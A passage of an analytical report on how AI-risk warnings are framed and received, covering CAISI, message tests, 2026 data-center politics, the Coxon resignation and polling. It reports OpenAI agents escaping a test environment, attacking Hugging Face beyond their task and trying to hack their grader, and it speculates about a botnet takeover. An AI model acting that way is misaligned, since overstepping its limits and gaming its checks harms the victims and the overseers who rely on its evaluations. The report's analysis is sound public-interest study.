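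The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would stay within the same standards agency and test AI systems through voluntary agreements with their developers. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, check the adversaries' systems for hidden flaws, and resist other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

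Loss of control is missing from this list. The department mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI only when it discusses systems built by adversaries. A test of an American model's cyber capabilities might still reveal that the model had deceived its developer, but nobody is assigned in the list to look for such deception.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, emphasised continuity and credited support from both parties and from industry for the survival of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both readings fit the department's statement, which kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks but also gave the center the duty of opposing foreign regulation, which is unrelated to testing.

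The administration mocked talk of safety but kept CAISI, a government body that tests AI for catastrophic misuse. This gives the message explanation some support, since officials apparently objected more to the word "safety" than to much of the work. But CAISI can't force a company to submit a model or delay a release. Companies had little reason to fight it under either name, so its survival doesn't show that security framing would protect a body with real power over them.

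### What the framing costs

The most obvious risk is an arms race. An official who hears that superintelligence would let one state dominate the world may decide that their own state should be the one to do it. Landau-Taylor made a similar prediction about warnings in general, and the security version seems more likely to prompt this response because it names the rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states already see AI this way, and they use MAIM to argue against a crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would try to sabotage it. But they also ask the United States to compete harder, and an official could easily adopt only that part of the strategy.

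Loss of control can be left out of a security framing even if the original version includes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses it at length and Kyle's statement mentions it, but the American task list does not. The omission matters because measures against hostile people don't necessarily work against the AI system itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, no criminal or foreign state was directing them. Defenders of security framing can fairly answer that some measures address both dangers. Safeguards against thieves copying a model also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and tests of a model's hacking skill are useful whether or not a person is directing it.

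Security framing also moves decisions towards agencies that work in secret. Under MAIM, intelligence services would judge whether a foreign project had become dangerous enough to sabotage, and the public could not check their evidence beforehand. The British institute now works closely with defence and intelligence bodies. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" might approve systems before they are ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry, and the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day it renamed the institute. Khlaaf also used security arguments, pointing out that adversaries could extract sensitive data from AI systems that armed forces rely on.

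Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed report on how a model helps make a biological weapon could help someone make one. But CAISI's evaluations are supposed to be unclassified, and Kyle promised to share the British institute's research with allies, though not necessarily with the public.

### When security warnings also count as fearmongering

Lutnick came close to accusing security advocates of fearmongering when he announced CAISI. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He was objecting to the use of national security as a pretext rather than to exaggerated threats. In the same announcement, he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

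Sacks made the more familiar charge that Amodei's warnings about biological weapons were hype, and members of Congress had made a similar complaint about the misuse scenarios in SB 1047. Neither Amodei nor the bill had to mention extinction to draw this criticism.

Lutnick, Sacks and the members of Congress were objecting to security arguments for limits on American developers. Officials seem to welcome such arguments when the limits fall on somebody else, as in Vance's promises about chip theft. This is the pattern the stakes explanation predicts.

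Opponents can also use security framing to argue against regulation. They warned, for example, that SB 1047 and compulsory testing would let China take the lead. Advocates who have told officials that the country must not fall behind China will find that objection awkward to answer, because any test that might stop a dangerous model can also delay a safe one.

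## Jobs, children and data centers as alternative messages

Security arguments are mostly meant for officials. Advocates who want to reach voters have more often recommended emphasizing concrete harms, and the main evidence for doing so is the October 2025 message test in which extinction came last. Campaigns against data centers in the American midterm elections a year later were a rougher test of that approach.

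### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 people in the United States, recruited through five online survey panels. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

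Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose ten people see the same four messages, and each picks a best and a worst. The simplest way to score a message is by subtracting its worst picks from its best picks and dividing the result by the number of times people saw it.

| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
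| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

In the real test, each message came up a little over three times per person, or about 3,500 times in all. MaxDiff has the advantage of forcing people to choose. When people rate messages on a scale instead, many give high marks to nearly everything, and some mark more harshly than others.

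Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme's score didn't depend on one well-worded message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

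The ranking varied with age. People over 65 responded most strongly to jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the results in calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

### What a ranking leaves out

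MaxDiff only compares messages with each other. The extinction message in the example would score −0.4 whether all ten people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of the messages moved anybody. The gap between themes may therefore be large or small in practice. In an earlier survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In other polls, a similar share of the public was concerned about losing control of AI, so the ranking can't simply reflect how many people worry about each subject.

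An average score can also hide a message's strongest supporters. A message that half the audience picks as best and the other half picks as worst scores zero, and so does one that nobody picks as either. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might do better with the divisive message.

Each theme was also represented by only three sentences. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one of them: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Weak sentences may have hurt the existential risk theme in the same way, and surveying more people wouldn't correct for that. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but they agree that researchers need to test many more messages.

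The test didn't measure whether people took action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The jobs theme, which scored highest, could therefore worry many people without leading them to contact their representatives.

The test also didn't measure backlash. Respondents weren't asked whether a message made them think less of the people behind it, and the test included no rebuttals from companies or hostile politicians. The results show which messages people prefer, which is only part of the argument that messaging caused the backlash.

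Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation. Months before the test, the foundation had announced that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream because people expected AI to affect their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. The extinction messages were therefore chosen by people who already thought extinction was a poor message. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the paper openly states many of its limits, but a fairer test would let each side write its own messages.

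### Death, fast growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail, but acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no experiments on AI to support them. Their own results fit some of the reasons better than others.

The claim that people dismiss reminders of death draws on terror management theory, which also holds that such reminders make people cling to their existing beliefs. That could help explain hostility as well as indifference, since people may resent anyone who threatens their beliefs. But some of the most effective material in the research was about death. Focus groups kept returning to Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who killed themselves after forming close attachments to chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill the reader too, also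 did better than messages about inequality, so defenders of the theory can't fully explain the results by saying that it concerns one's own death and not a stranger's.

The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is firmer. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. But people who underestimate how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, and jobs were still the most persuasive theme.

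The explanation that people need personal experience fits the ranking best, but only loosely. Most people have worked or know a child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Yet people over 65, many of whom have retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked children second. It may be enough that people can imagine the harm happening to someone they know.

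Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on Raine's suicide. Search data are volatile, but if examples are what matters, extinction warnings are at a disadvantage because people have no example to picture. A smaller disaster could partly solve that problem by providing one.

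### Dial tests before and after a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in the summer of 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced that argument with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped treating warnings of future catastrophe as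 fearmongering.

This result supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view of where to begin. The script that worked started with jobs, data centers, children and privacy, then described the attack, and only then raised the danger that AI itself might pose to people. But the result contradicts their stronger suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Participants engaged with it readily enough once they had an example, and some brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves.

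The account of the attack may not explain all of the improvement between the two rounds, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't name its client or give the number of participants. The opposing script was also easy to beat because people didn't believe its claims about miraculous gains in health and food production.

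In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If people want such rules anyway, arguing about extinction may add little support and give opponents something to attack. The argument would still matter for policies that make no sense without it, such as a long halt to AI development.

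Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these particular rules. Some conservative men objected that limits on American companies wouldn't bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

Message tests can also miss a subject altogether. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked 403 people about 16 concerns over AI in October 2025. It left out the effects of data centers on nearby communities, which it noticed becoming prominent during the study. Data centers weren't one of Seismic's six themes either. Within a year, they were the AI issue that politicians talked about most.

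### What the Senate vote can show

The Senate's vote against a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 is weak evidence that concrete-harm framing succeeded. The White House had backed the measure, according to California Insider, but only one senator voted to keep it. A senator worried about children, one worried about extinction and one who disliked Washington overruling the states would all have voted against it. Leicht's explanation, that the opposition looked spontaneous, concerns the messengers and would fit any of these three motives.

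### A pause call about water and electricity

In 2023 there was no call for a pause based only on present harm. The campaigns against data centers come close to one. They ask governments to halt construction of part of the AI industry, and they mostly talk about water, noise and electricity bills.

Public opinion quickly turned against data centers. A poll from September 2025, cited by Fortune (2025), found that 44% of Americans would welcome one nearby. By March 2026, Gallup found that 71% opposed local construction. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center then recorded a 12-point rise in opposition between late winter and summer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

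Politicians in both parties then backed limits on data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, PBS News reported. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", promised her own moratorium and won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that she and the Democrats who won in Ohio and Georgia all took hard-line positions on data centers and ended long Republican control of their states'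 governorships.

Voters also decided directly on local ballot measures to restrict data centers, and they approved nearly all of them, though counts differ. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters approved 40 of 41 measures, and that 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two defeats instead of one, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

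These results weaken the idea that the public dislikes any call to stop AI development. Many voters will support a moratorium if they can see what it protects. But a town that bans a data center gives up some construction jobs and tax revenue, and the company can build elsewhere. Residents can then still use new AI systems, which nobody could have done under the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wanted.

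Many opponents of data centers were also thinking more about their neighbourhood than about AI. An August 2026 survey asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers who ran it report that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found a closer connection between views on AI and views on data centers. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

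### What the polls measured

Some of the polls quoted in news reports after the election were the same survey. Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that a single firm, SSRS, surveyed voters for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS Now. It planned about 100,000 interviews, most of them before election day. CBS's report that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters and NBC's figure of 56% both came from this survey.

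Hart Research conducted another poll for Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports the results from Climate Power's own memo.

| Finding | Pollster | People asked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% oppose a data center in their community | University-style survey by the researchers who reported it | 1,000 adults, August 2026 | Talking Points Memo |
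| 3% name AI data centers as the country's most important issue | NBC News | Voters, October 2026 | Reason |
| 76% would oppose a new data center in their community | SSRS | Midterm voters | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| 23% call data centers "crucial" to their vote and 33% a "major" factor | SSRS | Midterm voters | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Two-thirds say AI will harm society more than help it | SSRS | Midterm voters | NDTV Profit |
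| Democrats have a 21-point advantage on data centers | Hart Research, for Climate Power | Voters in battleground districts, after the election | NJTODAY.NEWS |

The 3% and the 56% are compatible because NBC's October poll let people name only one issue, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues important. By that looser standard, 56% isn't especially high. Roughly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). The economy and the state of democracy came first when voters had to choose. Most voters had become concerned about data centers, but few considered them the most important issue.

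Data centers may have mattered more as part of the argument over prices. Christian Britschgi points out in Reason that voters mainly fear higher electricity bills, and that the cost of living was the leading concern in the October poll. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, anger at President Trump could have led the same people both to oppose data centers and to support Democrats.

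Other evidence suggests that the issue won few votes. Just before the election, campaign strategists from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements also tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi thinks this happened because Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving less to distinguish the candidates. Or Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try the subject. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, called talk of a data center election "wish-casting" and said that voters had judged Trump and his economy. He speaks for the technology industry, but with Trump's approval at 38%, his explanation is enough to explain most of the result.

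### Whether concrete messages avoided the backlash

Messages about jobs, children and data centers still drew opposition from the industry. In June 2026, when few politicians had yet endorsed a ban or pause, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the industry had spent millions attacking its political opponents. Some trade unions also supported data centers because of the construction jobs, which divided Democrats. Advocates who campaign on jobs can therefore find workers opposing them. In Maine, the legislature passed a moratorium on new data centers, but the governor vetoed it.

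Concrete messages also attracted insults. Trump said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" and "crime-infested areas" should go without a data center. Britschgi, who sympathises with the industry, called the public's change of mind a "moral panic". A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had warned that the industry might dismiss campaigns about everyday harm as a "moral panic". Sacks had already treated forecasts of job losses as doomer talk.

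Campaigning on child safety did not stop an industry-funded group from spending against a candidate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate seat, campaigned for stronger protection of children online and for phone-free schools. A super PAC linked to Leading the Future still spent millions on her opponent. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, as saying the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from "AI safety or tech industry regulation at all". Haworth opposes the network, but its choice of races fits her description.

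Whether data centers became a partisan issue is harder to judge. By Climate Power's account, neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, and Democrats led by 21 points on election day. Democrats paid for $234 million of the $311 million in advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, and Republicans paid for $71 million. This roughly fits the publicity explanation, which predicts that even an ordinary issue becomes partisan when it gains attention. But the pollster's client wanted Democrats to adopt the issue, and Climate Power's account covers only battleground districts.

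Voters were less divided than the politicians. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed one but still voted for Republican candidates. In Wisconsin's race for governor, Republican Tom Tiffany used the message too, spending more than $1 million on advertisements that called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley", according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Crowley replied by attacking Tiffany's record in Congress, and won.

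Opponents fought back against these messages as they had in 2023, but with less success. Ridicule could isolate people who feared a machine takeover, because many listeners already found the idea strange. But a politician who mocks people for worrying about their electricity bills is mocking most voters. The industry's preferred security argument also did poorly with voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist with technology and telecoms clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where Republicans needed it.

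This partly supports the message explanation. Messages about concrete harms seem to limit the damage from ridicule, and they persuaded politicians in both parties to support moratoriums. They did little to prevent lobbying, which depended on the costs to companies, as the stakes explanation predicts.

### Whether the resulting rules would address extinction

People who fear extinction could object that a campaign about electricity bills will win rules only about electricity bills. Climate Power wants technology companies to pay for the power they use, run new data centers on clean energy and give communities a say over construction. A company could do all three and still train a dangerous system. Rules about children could be just as narrow. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves worry that campaigns might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving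 governments any power over the most capable models.

A moratorium on data centers could do more to slow AI development, because training large models takes a lot of computing power. Brad Carson of Public First called Hinojosa's victory "truly earth-shaking" for AI, since so much of the construction is in Texas. A moratorium's effect depends on whether companies can build elsewhere. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers overseas, so he apparently thought some might.

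The usual reply is that public attention makes stronger rules possible. Trippenbach and colleagues use suicides linked to chatbots as their example. A legislator who wants to prevent them might require safety tests before release, outside audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help against a model that could escape control. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one political cause. They call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, and they say the broader rules will come only if advocates deliberately ask for them.

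Some advocates and politicians have begun to use concerns about jobs, children and data centers to press for broader AI rules. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, held a rally at the site of a data center for OpenAI and Oracle and said that officials should approve no more data centers "until we have federal-level guardrails", according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised after her re-election to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. SB 53 is the best example so far of a law on catastrophic risk with support from parents' groups and unions, though the bill already covered catastrophic risks before most of the public had heard of it.

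Public anger gives legislators a reason to pass some law on AI, but its contents still depend on whoever drafts the bill and on the lobbyists who try to change it. The objection to campaigning on everyday harm will look right if Congress responds to the 2026 elections only with rules on electricity prices and children's chatbots. If it also requires testing of the most capable models, those campaigns will have achieved something that three years of extinction warnings had not.

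## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and how they were received

Eight weeks before the midterm elections, while candidates argued about data centers and electricity bills, a researcher at Anthropic brought the risk of human extinction from AI back into the news. His claims closely resembled the warnings made in 2023, but far more people heard them, and several leading politicians took his side.

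### A resignation and a number

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives use milder words with the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

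His demand was milder than his forecast. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down, but he thought preventing a worldwide race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was mostly concerned about what competition would lead the companies to do later.

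Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026) included that admission in the summary of her report, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also wrote that present models carry little risk, and that he was worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 10% figure often circulated without this qualification.

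### The Hugging Face breach and Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive himself called for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face breach and AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed to AI increasingly helping to build its successors.

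In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack computers. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

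The breach hurt nobody and cost little. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Some news outlets misreported the breach. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* called it a joint project of the two companies, although Hugging Face was the victim.

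Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
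3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

He said this did not mean halting training. He still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but it doesn't fully answer the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories also wanted time to set up regulators. Amodei himself listed more time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

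### Executives agree and politicians divide

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis expressed support. Neither Altman nor Hassabis had signed the 2023 pause letter.

The executives were agreeing to different things. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

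Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation. Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. On 15 September, he and Steve Bannon headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly, which Common Dreams covered. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also backed a slower, more cautious approach.

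Many of these politicians linked the warning to causes they already supported. Sanders told the forum that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were safeguards and compulsory testing, and blamed political corruption for the lack of them. He said AI should not be a partisan issue, but in the same message accused President Trump of letting the industry do as it liked in return for its support.

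Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese reaction was hostile for the opposite reason. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global rule-making. The charge had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

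### Why this warning travelled further

There are several proposed explanations for Coxon's reach. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his posts with earlier warnings from industry insiders.

| Warning | Date | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
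| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Being an insider can't explain this by itself, since Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Geoffrey Hinton was far better known than Coxon when he left Google in 2023. More unusually, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, including Hubinger and the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account just after he had accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

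The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests when he calls Leike's post nearly identical. Leike complained that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma warned that the world was "in peril". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon's message was the most frightening of the three and reached the most people, although the larger audience may have had other causes.

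A closer comparison is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had signatories more senior than Coxon and came after OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped a test environment. Yet Lichtenberg judges that it did not bring the quick response from both parties that Coxon got, so senior insiders and news of an escape were evidently not enough to produce one. But between July and September, OpenAI and METR also published detailed reports on the breach and the election drew nearer, which may help explain the difference.

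Lichtenberg gives most weight to the public mood. When Hinton gave his warning, the public was mostly astonished by ChatGPT, and data centers were not yet a political issue. Three separate trackers show opinion on data centers moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. So when Coxon resigned, many people were already angry with the industry, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

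He also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one. An accident of timing on social media may start a cascade, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that his forecast is better than Hinton's.

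### Four polls in three weeks

Pollsters quickly asked Americans what they thought of the warnings. Politico commissioned its survey from Public First, a London research firm unrelated to the super PAC of the same name, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures. The Quinnipiac University Poll published its own results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

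| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Same | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
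| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Same | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but they didn't necessarily expect it to happen. "Moderate" doesn't refer to an agreed probability, and somebody who puts the chance of such a disaster at 2% might reasonably choose it. Quinnipiac's question was even easier to agree with, because it asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen.

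Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico offered two options, which Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases as pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, or continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Someone who is just content with today's chatbots could have chosen the pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which was more popular than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign that asks only for a pause may therefore turn away many people who want a slower pace.

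People who voted for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024 differed less over the danger of AI than over whether to pause it. In all, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that nearly half of Trump voters didn't want the United States to fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. This suggests that partisanship had affected views on a pause more than beliefs about the risk.

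Public First also surveyed over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of these countries and the United States, between 45% and 51% preferred a pause, and a majority saw at least a moderate risk.

Even after a month of news about extinction, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, the danger described in security framings. Another 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

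### Whether more people believed it than before

Belief in the danger had been high for years. In the 2023 poll that the Center for AI Safety cited, 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In October 2025, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) found that 63% of 2,000 adults thought people could use AI in dangerous ways within the next few years. The question's examples included building weapons and blackmailing users, so it measured fear of misuse. These polls were worded differently from the Politico survey, so their similar percentages can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in belief.

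The best measure of public opinion just before the warnings comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore ranked other issues above AI. This suggests that many did not mean the forecast literally, and some may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. It also shows how much attention to the risk could grow without anyone changing their mind about it.

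Other attitudes barely moved in September. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The proportion who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but this may be chance, as the poll's margin of error is three points. Gallup (2026) had already found earlier in the year that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years. In February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one.

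Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown either. In 2023, a YouGov poll found that 58–61% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording, and 19–23% would oppose it. Politico's 48% is lower, perhaps because its question mentioned the benefits people would give up.

The main change in September was probably that people paid more attention. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Repeating Jain's question about important issues would better test whether the warnings raised salience, but no published survey appears to have done so since Coxon's resignation.

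### A cult, a sales pitch and a hoax

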